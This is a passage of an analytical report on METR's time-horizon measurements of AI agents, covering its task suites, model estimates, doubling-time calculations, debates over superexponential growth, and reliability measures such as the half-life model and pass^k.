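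The people whose times set the scale are new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An engineer who already knows the code might need much less time. A 24-hour horizon would therefore mean three working days for a capable newcomer, but possibly much less for an experienced employee. Steinhardt did not say which kind of worker he meant.

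The measure works only where human time predicts difficulty for AI. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian note that the correlation was low when METR tried the same analysis on video-understanding tasks. The formula would still produce a horizon for those tasks, but it would not mean much.

### Two suites and their results

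METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, of which 14 took people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mainly because descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to cheat on.

The table gives METR's estimates for selected models. The ranges are 95% intervals, and a dash marks a figure not included here. The TH1.1 estimates at 50% predate a correction METR made in March 2026, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

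| Model | Released | 50% horizon on TH1, minutes | 50% horizon on TH1.1, minutes | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 37 seconds (TH1.1) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 34 seconds (TH1.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 20 minutes (TH1) |
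| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | 20 minutes (TH1) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 25 minutes (TH1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 (59–252) | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 720 (318–3,960) | 63 minutes (TH1.1, before the correction) |

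The familiar figure for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, comes from the older suite, TH1. On TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon is more than an hour longer and GPT-4's is shorter, so GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's, up from 26 times on TH1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Comparisons between models should therefore use figures from the same suite, and any report of a single horizon should name the suite.

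METR changed its software at the same time, from its own Vivaria platform to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks on both platforms. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had horizons of 122 and 164 minutes. METR attributes only a small part of the overall change to the software, but it found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same on the two platforms, at 116 and 119 minutes.

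The 80% horizons are much shorter and deserve more attention than they get. Claude Opus 4.6 reached several hours at 50% but only about one hour at 80%. The 80% figure is more useful to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

The 80% figures are disputed. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argues that they are about ten times too long because METR's model leaves out how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. An agent might have an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task but a lower average over all one-hour tasks, because some are far harder than others. However, METR's curve is fitted to success rates across all the tasks, including the hard ones, so it should already reflect that lower average. Nguyen and Fithian built a model that allows for varying difficulty. When they averaged over that variation, the success curves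 for the strongest AI systems were nearly the same as those from a simple logistic fit. A tenfold error for those systems therefore seems unlikely.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

Tasks close in length to an agent's horizon contribute most to the estimate of that horizon, and METR has never had many of them at the lengths that matter most. The LessWrong user shash42 points out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. Shorter and longer tasks also inform the estimate, but only through the assumption that the fitted curve has the right shape.

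The human times for tasks of eight hours or more are also weak. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of that length in TH1.1, and estimated the other 26. Cost is probably part of the reason. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of professionals' time, and thirty such tasks at four attempts each would take 4,800 hours, not counting time spent by people who give up.

Errors in the human times directly affect the horizon. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to estimate how large this effect could be. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, because such errors partly cancel out across tasks. A systematic error would matter far more. If it were as large as the usual spread between one person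 and another, it would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 12 hours could mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

There are known reasons to expect systematic errors in both directions. METR ignores the times of people who fail. In the earlier example, if a fourth person had worked for eight hours without finishing, the human time would still be 90 minutes. Counting that attempt as 480 minutes, the least it could have taken, gives 137 minutes. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR also says its human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, because its testers start with so little context. For a scorer interested in experienced staff, that would make the published horizons too long, and nobody has shown that this cancels the effect of ignoring failures.

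Most of these problems arose together in measuring Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March, it corrected a mistake in the fitting. The software had used a penalized regression, which trades some fit to the data for smaller coefficients, although METR had meant to find the best-fitting curve.

A penalty on the slope makes the curve too flat, so a strong agent's curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 5 hours if its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, and 6.8 hours if they fall by 0.5.

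The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by two and a half hours, to about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote that she did not take the number literally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The correction is small compared with that range, and so is the difference between most pairs of models that people rank by horizon.

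The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 consistently failed few of the tasks, which makes it hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval, 66 hours, is well outside the range METR tested.

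This estimate is only weak evidence about whether agents could finish three-day tasks, as projected. Its center is below the 16-to-40-hour range that would count as a hit, but its interval covers the entire range and extends past both ends. It is still strong evidence that agents had improved greatly on GPT-4's four minutes.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called TH1.1 "nearly saturated". On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. The hit range begins at 16 hours, so from then on TH1.1 could show that an agent was close to Steinhardt's guess, but not whether it had met or passed it.

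METR also did not measure every major release. On its page, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without a horizon, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. A gap in the chart therefore does not show whether progress had paused.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR responded to the ceiling on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update brings in much longer tasks, judged by the time a person would probably need for them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also adds more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment.

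The result that drew the most attention concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The figure is second-hand and comes without the success rate, the uncertainty interval or the number of tasks near that length, all of which a scorer needs. If it refers to a 50% horizon, that horizon is roughly 40 hours, more than three times the estimate for Opus 4.6 nine months earlier.

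Forty hours is also the upper limit of the range that counts as a hit. A horizon of 36 hours would make Steinhardt's guess look right so far, while one of 45 would mean that agents had passed it four years early. "About a work week" could describe either figure. A scorer should use METR's own estimate with its interval, or record the figure as provisional if only the press version is available.

Nguyen and Fithian pointed out in October a further problem with longer tasks that a tighter interval would not solve: nobody knows how difficulty for AI grows with human time beyond about a day. Difficulty might keep rising steadily with each doubling of human time. It might level off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, so that an agent could go from a 12-hour horizon to a 40-hour one with only a modest gain in ability. Or it might rise more steeply, so that the same jump would represent more progress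 than it appears to. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time whenever a suite gets longer tasks. Steinhardt's guess is about a length of work, so a 40-hour horizon counts as 40 hours in all three cases. How difficulty grows matters more for extending the trend to weeks and months.

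## Estimating how fast task length is doubling

A time horizon measures agents' ability at a single date. A scorer also needs the growth rate, usually given as a doubling time, to extend the measurements to 2030 or to judge whether a new result is surprising.

### Why two measurements are not enough

If the horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ in m months, then

doubling time = m × ln 2 / ln(h₂ / h₁)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, or 720 minutes, in February 2026. That gives

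6 × 0.693 / ln(720 / 137) = 2.5 months.

The arithmetic is right, but GPT-5's 137 minutes comes from TH1, while the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from TH1.1. GPT-5's horizon on TH1.1 is 214 minutes, and the same formula then gives a doubling time of 3.4 months.

Even within one suite, the estimated doubling time depends on the choice of endpoints. Measuring growth up to Claude Opus 4.6 gives 3.9 months when starting from o3 in April 2025, but 2.1 months when starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6. People also tend to do this calculation just after a new model sets a record, and a record is more likely than an ordinary result to be inflated by chance.

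Uncertainty in one model's horizon can make a doubling time measured over a short period very imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since GPT-5 could be anywhere from 1.4 to 10.5 months, even if GPT-5's horizon is exactly right. Over the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the estimated doubling time is 4.6 months, and the same interval gives a much narrower range of 3.5 to 5.4 months.

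### Fitting a line through the frontier models

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a line, which avoids having to pick endpoints. It takes the models that were the best available at release, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If the logarithm is to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per month, and 1 divided by the slope is the doubling time in months.

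Six of the TH1.1 horizons are enough to show how this works.

| Model | Months after GPT-4 | 50% horizon, minutes | log₂ of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 25 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 320 | 8.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 720 | 9.49 |

The slope is 0.212 doublings a month, so the doubling time is 4.7 months. Without GPT-4, the doubling time is 3.7 months. GPT-4 has this much influence because it is so far in time from the other five models, which cover only a year. The five-model estimate is also more sensitive to errors in the most recent measurements. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 24 hours, the five-model estimate would fall from 3.7 to 3.0 months, while the six-model estimate would fall from 4.7 to 4.4.

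A scorer therefore has to trade precision against relevance. A long period gives a steadier estimate, but it averages over years in which companies trained models quite differently.

### METR's successive estimates

METR originally reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It published most of the later figures with TH1.1 in January 2026. The last row of the table shows the trend across TH1.1 and TH2, from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. A dash marks an interval not included here.

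| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | TH1 | 6.4 months (196 days) | 5.3–7.3 months |
| 2019–2025 | TH1 before 2023, then TH1.1 | 6.5 months (197 days) | – |
| From 2023 | TH1 | 5.4 months (165 days) | 4.2–6.9 months |
| From 2023 | TH1.1 | 4.3 months (131 days) | 3.5–5.3 months |
| From 2024 | TH1 | 3.6 months (109 days) | – |
| From 2024 | TH1.1 | 2.9 months (89 days) | – |
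| Through November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | about 3.6 months | – |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the period measured than on the task suite. On TH1 alone, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens it from 6.4 months to 3.6. Estimates that start in 2024 rest on few models, so they deserve less weight.

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 5.4 to 4.3 months mainly because the tasks changed, not because agents sped up, since the two estimates use largely the same models. On TH1, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 5.7 doublings in 32 months. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings. About four fifths of the extra growth comes from GPT-4's lower score on the new suite, and the rest comes from Opus 4.5's higher score.

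METR notes that 4.3 months lies inside the older estimate's interval, but this is weak reassurance. The interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, but METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, revising some of them.

New models had a smaller effect on the long-run figure. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the historical doubling time at about 210 days. Adding the models from the rest of that year brought the TH1 estimate to 196 days. Switching to TH1.1 then left the long-run trend unchanged, partly because METR did not rerun the models from before 2023.

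The November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months implies tenfold growth in task length a year. This suggests an acceleration when compared with the 4.3-month doubling time since 2023, but a slowdown when compared with the 2.9 months since 2024. Separating the effect of TH2's tasks from that of the new models would require measuring several models on both suites, as in the January comparison. Until that is done, the fall from 4.3 to 3.6 months is not good evidence that agents began to improve faster during 2026.

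### Whether growth is faster than exponential

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and appears as a straight line on METR's chart. Growth is superexponential, or faster than exponential, if the doubling time keeps shrinking. For example, if the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 43 months (4.3 / 0.1), after which the horizon is infinite.

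An infinite horizon means that the agent's chance of success no longer falls as tasks get longer. Cotra gives a reason to think something like this could happen. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into smaller pieces, and a project of several years almost always does. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, manager agents might divide a project of any size and hand out the parts. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

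The measurements show some acceleration. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the TH1.1 results, notes that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. But this could be a single step from a slower exponential to a faster one. The post attributes the step to reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, and the post expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, when that share would no longer be small.

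Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, tested without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

A second possible cause is AI that helps with AI research. The most direct evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Such feedback could keep shortening the doubling time. However,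 the estimate is about one company's overall progress, so it doesn't justify halving a time-horizon doubling time. It is also hard for others to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, doubling every 5.2 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 compared with every 4.4 months, using estimates from before METR's March 2026 correction for both. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others that projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 was released a few weeks into 2026 with an 80% horizon of about one hour. The *AI 2027* curve was therefore too steep at 80%, although a less steep superexponential curve could still be right.

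The difference between the doubling times at 50% and 80% success may not be real, though. METR warns that its 80% horizons are not independent estimates, since one two-parameter curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks. METR later compared a dozen or so ways of fitting the curve by how well each predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best method gave every model the same slope, which makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two have identical doubling times.

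*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* offers a different argument that METR's chart understates progress. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so human workers may not meet METR's standard of 50% success at every length. The post instead compares agents with people, and on that measure it estimated that human-level horizons would arrive in early 2026, or late 2026 with a stronger human baseline. The figure in the title, equal to about 845,000 years of work, is a reason for caution. The comparison requires human success rates on METR's longest tasks, for which METR has few human attempts.

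In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four plausible curves to the TH1.1 data. The curves were similar for the past and predicted held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The horizon probably grew faster after 2024 than before, but we can't yet tell from the data whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. A scorer who extrapolates should therefore show at least one straight and one curved trend.

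### Why early doublings may have been cheaper

The argument so far treats every doubling as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks with the results of 26 AI systems. Their more detailed model gives each AI system an ability, α, and each task a difficulty, θ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − βθ))

Here *p* is the probability of success, and *β*, which is the same for every system, sets how sharply success depends on difficulty. This is an item-response model, which designers of school tests use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

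Nguyen and Fithian use human time only to predict a task's difficulty. They model difficulty as the sum of a curve in the logarithm of human time, an effect shared by the task's family of similar tasks, and a remainder specific to the task. METR's method in effect assumes that the curve is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a spline, a curve made of smooth pieces joined together, which they constrain never to slope downward. To get a 50% horizon, they average the chance of success over the possible difficulties of tasks of a given length, and find the length at which that average is 50%.

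The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. To check that the bend was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their point estimates were better than those of the straight-line version on all 12 scores they used. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

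This matters for any trend that starts from GPT-4, whose TH1.1 horizon of 3.5 minutes is inside the flat stretch. Going from 3.5 minutes to 30 takes 3.1 doublings, and going from 30 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes another 4.6. If all 7.7 doublings count equally, the 35 months between the two models give an average doubling time of 4.6 months. In the extreme case where the first 3.1 required no improvement at all, only the other 4.6 count, and the average is 7.6 months. The true doubling time is probably somewhere between.

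Growth did not slow once models left the flat stretch. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour, each doubling took 5.6 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, each took 3.3 months, even though these doublings were harder. A two-point comparison is weak evidence, but this one suggests that ability grew faster after early 2025.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth. The abilities estimated by their model, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's chart (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). They suggest that METR's method may have been measuring ability, and that the error arises when ability is converted into task lengths between 2 and 30 minutes.

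In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to all such scales because no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius are equal steps in temperature. Without equal units, he argues, nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially", has hit a wall or has made a big leap, because stretching the scale would change the answer. The flat stretch is an example, since ten times the minutes means a small gain at one point on the scale and a large one at another.

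I think this objection is right about capability but applies much less to a forecast about time. Steinhardt guessed a length of work, and an hour of human time is the same unit at every point on the chart. It is therefore meaningful to say that the horizon doubled in four months, and that claim can be right or wrong, but it isn't meaningful to say that AI became twice as capable or to base an argument on that.

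### Which errors change the doubling time

ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the November 2026 reanalysis, while a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not affect the doubling time if it multiplied every horizon by the same number. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor of 2.3 would move the date at which agents reach a given task length by about five months.

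An error changes the slope only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people working on its harder tasks, and the available data cannot rule this out. If so, the measured times for those tasks are too short, and so are the horizons of recent models. If a typical tester would have needed twice as long on the tasks that determine the horizon of Opus 4.6, and the times for short tasks are correct, the doubling time since GPT-4 would fall from 4.6 to 4.0 months.

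Noise in the task-length estimates also causes an error in the other direction. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true time, and the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely than others to be overestimated. One attempt to correct for this lowers the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 30% would lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4 from 4.6 to 4.9 months, and cutting it by 60% would lengthen it to 5.5 months. Choosing a different reasonable curve has about as much effect, reducing recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would give a doubling time of 5.0 months.

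None of these corrections alone brings the doubling time since GPT-4 back to seven months. Their effects could add up, though some partly cancel each other out.

### Whether the trend holds outside METR's tasks

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026) disputes the evidence behind the trend. METR had defended the trend partly by showing similar trends on other benchmarks. For example, it found exponential growth with an even shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software, though it suspected that the doubling time was shorter partly because of how the benchmark estimates human time.

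In a reply on Transformer, the critic argues that these benchmarks cannot confirm one another, and that having many of them is little better than having one, because they share the same faults. Annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and the leading companies aggressively tune their models for all of them.

One version of this worry is that training on the public tasks in METR's suite has inflated the scores. METR's best evidence against it comes from recalculating the horizons without those tasks, which should shorten them if the scores were inflated. About 85% of the TH1.1 tasks are private, so companies can't easily train on them. For most models, METR found that the 50% horizon changed by only 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because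 it did extremely well on the five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. With only the private tasks, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be about 5.0 months instead of 4.6.

So the growth on METR's tasks does not depend on leaked answers. But a weaker version of Witkin's point about tuning still holds, because a company that trains heavily on checkable programming will improve most at checkable programming. The doubling times above describe that kind of work and may not apply to messier jobs. For example, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that task lengths on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

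### Checks for a quoted doubling time

- **Period.** Find the first and last release dates. A start in 2019, 2023 or 2024 can by itself more than double the result.
- **Suite.** Make sure that both ends use the same tasks and the same version of the analysis, or that somebody has measured several models on both.
- **Models.** Count them, and refit the line without the first and then without the last. If the answer moves by a month or more, quote a range.
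- **Success rate.** Compare 50% horizons only with 50% horizons.
- **Starting length.** If the trend begins below 30 minutes, fit it again from 30 minutes upwards.
- **Shape.** Ask whether a curved line would fit as well, and how different its forecast would be.
- **Kind of work.** Unless there is separate evidence, apply the figure only to software tasks that a program can score.

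## Checking how reliably agents repeat a success

The doubling times above are for task lengths at which agents fail half the time. That measure fits Steinhardt's guess about a typical run, but it isn't enough to test a claim about unattended work. An agent with a 24-hour horizon would still fail about half of all jobs that take three working days. Kokotajlo and Cotra also used the word "reliably" in their projections, and few people would call a 50% success rate reliable.

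### Choosing a success rate for the job

How high the success rate has to be depends mostly on what a failure costs. Suppose a successful run saves a person S hours and a failed run costs F hours, counting the time it takes to discover and undo the damage. Leaving the agent alone then pays, on average, if its chance of success p is high enough that

p > F / (S + F)

If an agent saves eight hours each time it completes a job, the success rate it needs to break even depends on how much time a failure wastes. It needs to succeed only 11% of the time if automatic tests expose the failure and the cleanup takes an hour, 83% if a hidden mistake wastes 40 hours of a colleague's time, and 99% if the mistake wastes 800 hours.

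No single success rate makes an agent reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable for unattended work. People review a coding assistant's output before it takes effect, which is how such tools could spread despite their mistakes.

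### Compounding errors

If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the job 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real agents often do better, partly because they fix some of their mistakes. If the agent fixes four out of five mistakes, only 1% of steps leave an unfixed mistake, and it finishes the job 82% of the time.

Failures also cluster by task. Suppose the agent gets 99.5% of steps right on half of all jobs and 90.5% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent finishes 90% of the first group and 14% of the second, or 52% overall. Average accuracy per step is therefore not enough to predict how many jobs an agent will finish.

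But accuracy per step can also fall as a run gets longer. Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, told them at each turn which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total.

If every step had the same accuracy p, half of all runs would last at least ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps before the first error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a benchmark of short questions, makes error-free runs ten times as long. This is the illusion the title refers to. Progress can look slow on short tasks while the length of task that models can finish is growing fast.

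In the experiments, accuracy per step fell as the runs went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their earlier ones. Larger models lasted for more turns, but size alone did not eliminate this tendency. Models that reasoned before answering were much less prone to it.

A later result suggests that the length of a request itself affects accuracy. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two open reasoning models, comparing requests for a certain number of steps with requests for twice as many. Accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, was lower in the longer version every time. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists in the longer version's prompt. The tasks were artificial, so the effect on real work may be smaller or larger. If it carries over, splitting a long job into short ones will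 help more than the compounding arithmetic predicts.

### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord turned compounding into a model of the whole success curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. Its success rate then falls exponentially:

success = 2^(−t / h)

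Here *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. Ord called *h* a half-life because radioactive atoms decay in the same way. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The earlier calculation of how long 80% of runs would last if half lasted 24 hours relied on this assumption.

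Ord judged that the model, which has one parameter, fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own two-parameter logistic curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15.

The half-life model fits GPT-5 less well. From GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 137 × log₂(1 / 0.8) = 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was 25. This overestimate grows at higher success rates.

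| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon in the half-life model | GPT-5's horizon on a logistic curve through METR's two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

For tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts lower success rates than the logistic curve. It gives GPT-5 about a 1 in 1,500 chance of finishing a 24-hour task, while the logistic curve gives it 1 in 8. Both numbers are extrapolations, and the gap between them shows how much the choice of curve matters when using results from short tasks to predict success on three-day ones.

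People depart from a constant failure rate even more than GPT-5 does. On METR's tasks, they succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant failure rate and a half-life of 1.5 hours, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, though he noted that pooling people of different ability would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

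The same kind of pooling could explain GPT-5's result. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 40 minutes on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon is 27 minutes. A single half-life of two hours would put the 80% horizon at about 38 minutes. The half-life model therefore fails for the whole set, even though the agent's failure rate stays constant during each task.

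Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. By 2026, he had concluded from newer curve fits that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, and that their risk of failing declines as a task goes on. Zhao objects that a horizon curve can't show this. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as GPT-5's is, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising, depending on how much the tasks differ.

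A scorer can use the half-life model for a rough estimate when only a 50% horizon is available, but how well the model fits is weak evidence of how agents fail. The curve alone does not show that an agent that gets through the first day of a job is likely to get through the second.

### Why 99% horizons are missing

The two curves in the table differ by a factor of four at 99%, and METR does not publish a measurement that could show which is right. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent runs with no failures, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. That requires closer to 300 different tasks than six runs at each of 50, because an agent's runs at the same task tend to end the same way.

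If GPT-5's curve is right, those tasks would have to take people about 30 seconds each, and METR points out that such short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. They would also have to be nearly flawless, because if one task in a hundred were impossible, even a perfect agent could score at most 99%.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at 50% and 80%. On GPT-5's logistic curve, the 50% horizon is about 2.5 doublings longer than the 80% horizon and about 8 doublings longer than the 99% horizon. If METR is right and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would reach a given task length at 80% success roughly nine months after reaching it at 50%, and at 99% success almost two and a half years after. Under the half-life model, the delays are six months and 22 months. METR inferred the similar pace from 50% and 80% horizons that come from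 the same fitted curve, so the estimated delay for 99% is little more than a guess.

In METR's estimates from before the March correction, the 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about 14 times for Claude Opus 4.6. If the work week that the press reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, those ratios suggest that its 80% horizon may be only three to seven hours.

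### Success on every try

A more direct way to test reliability is to give an agent the same task several times. The usual statistic is pass^k, the chance that all *k* tries succeed. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests such as refunds and booking changes. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds.

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is

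pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With five successes in six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them avoid the failure. The agent therefore scores 33% on pass^4, although it scores 83% on a single try and 100% on pass@4.

If a program can pick out the one good attempt and discard the failures, as with a mathematical proof, pass@k is the better guide to what the agent can deliver. pass^k is better when every attempt takes effect, as with refunds.

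GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon and always failed on another third. If it had an even chance on each try at the remaining tasks, it would score 50% on a single try, about 35% on pass^4 (success on all four tries) and about 65% on pass@4 (success on at least one of four).

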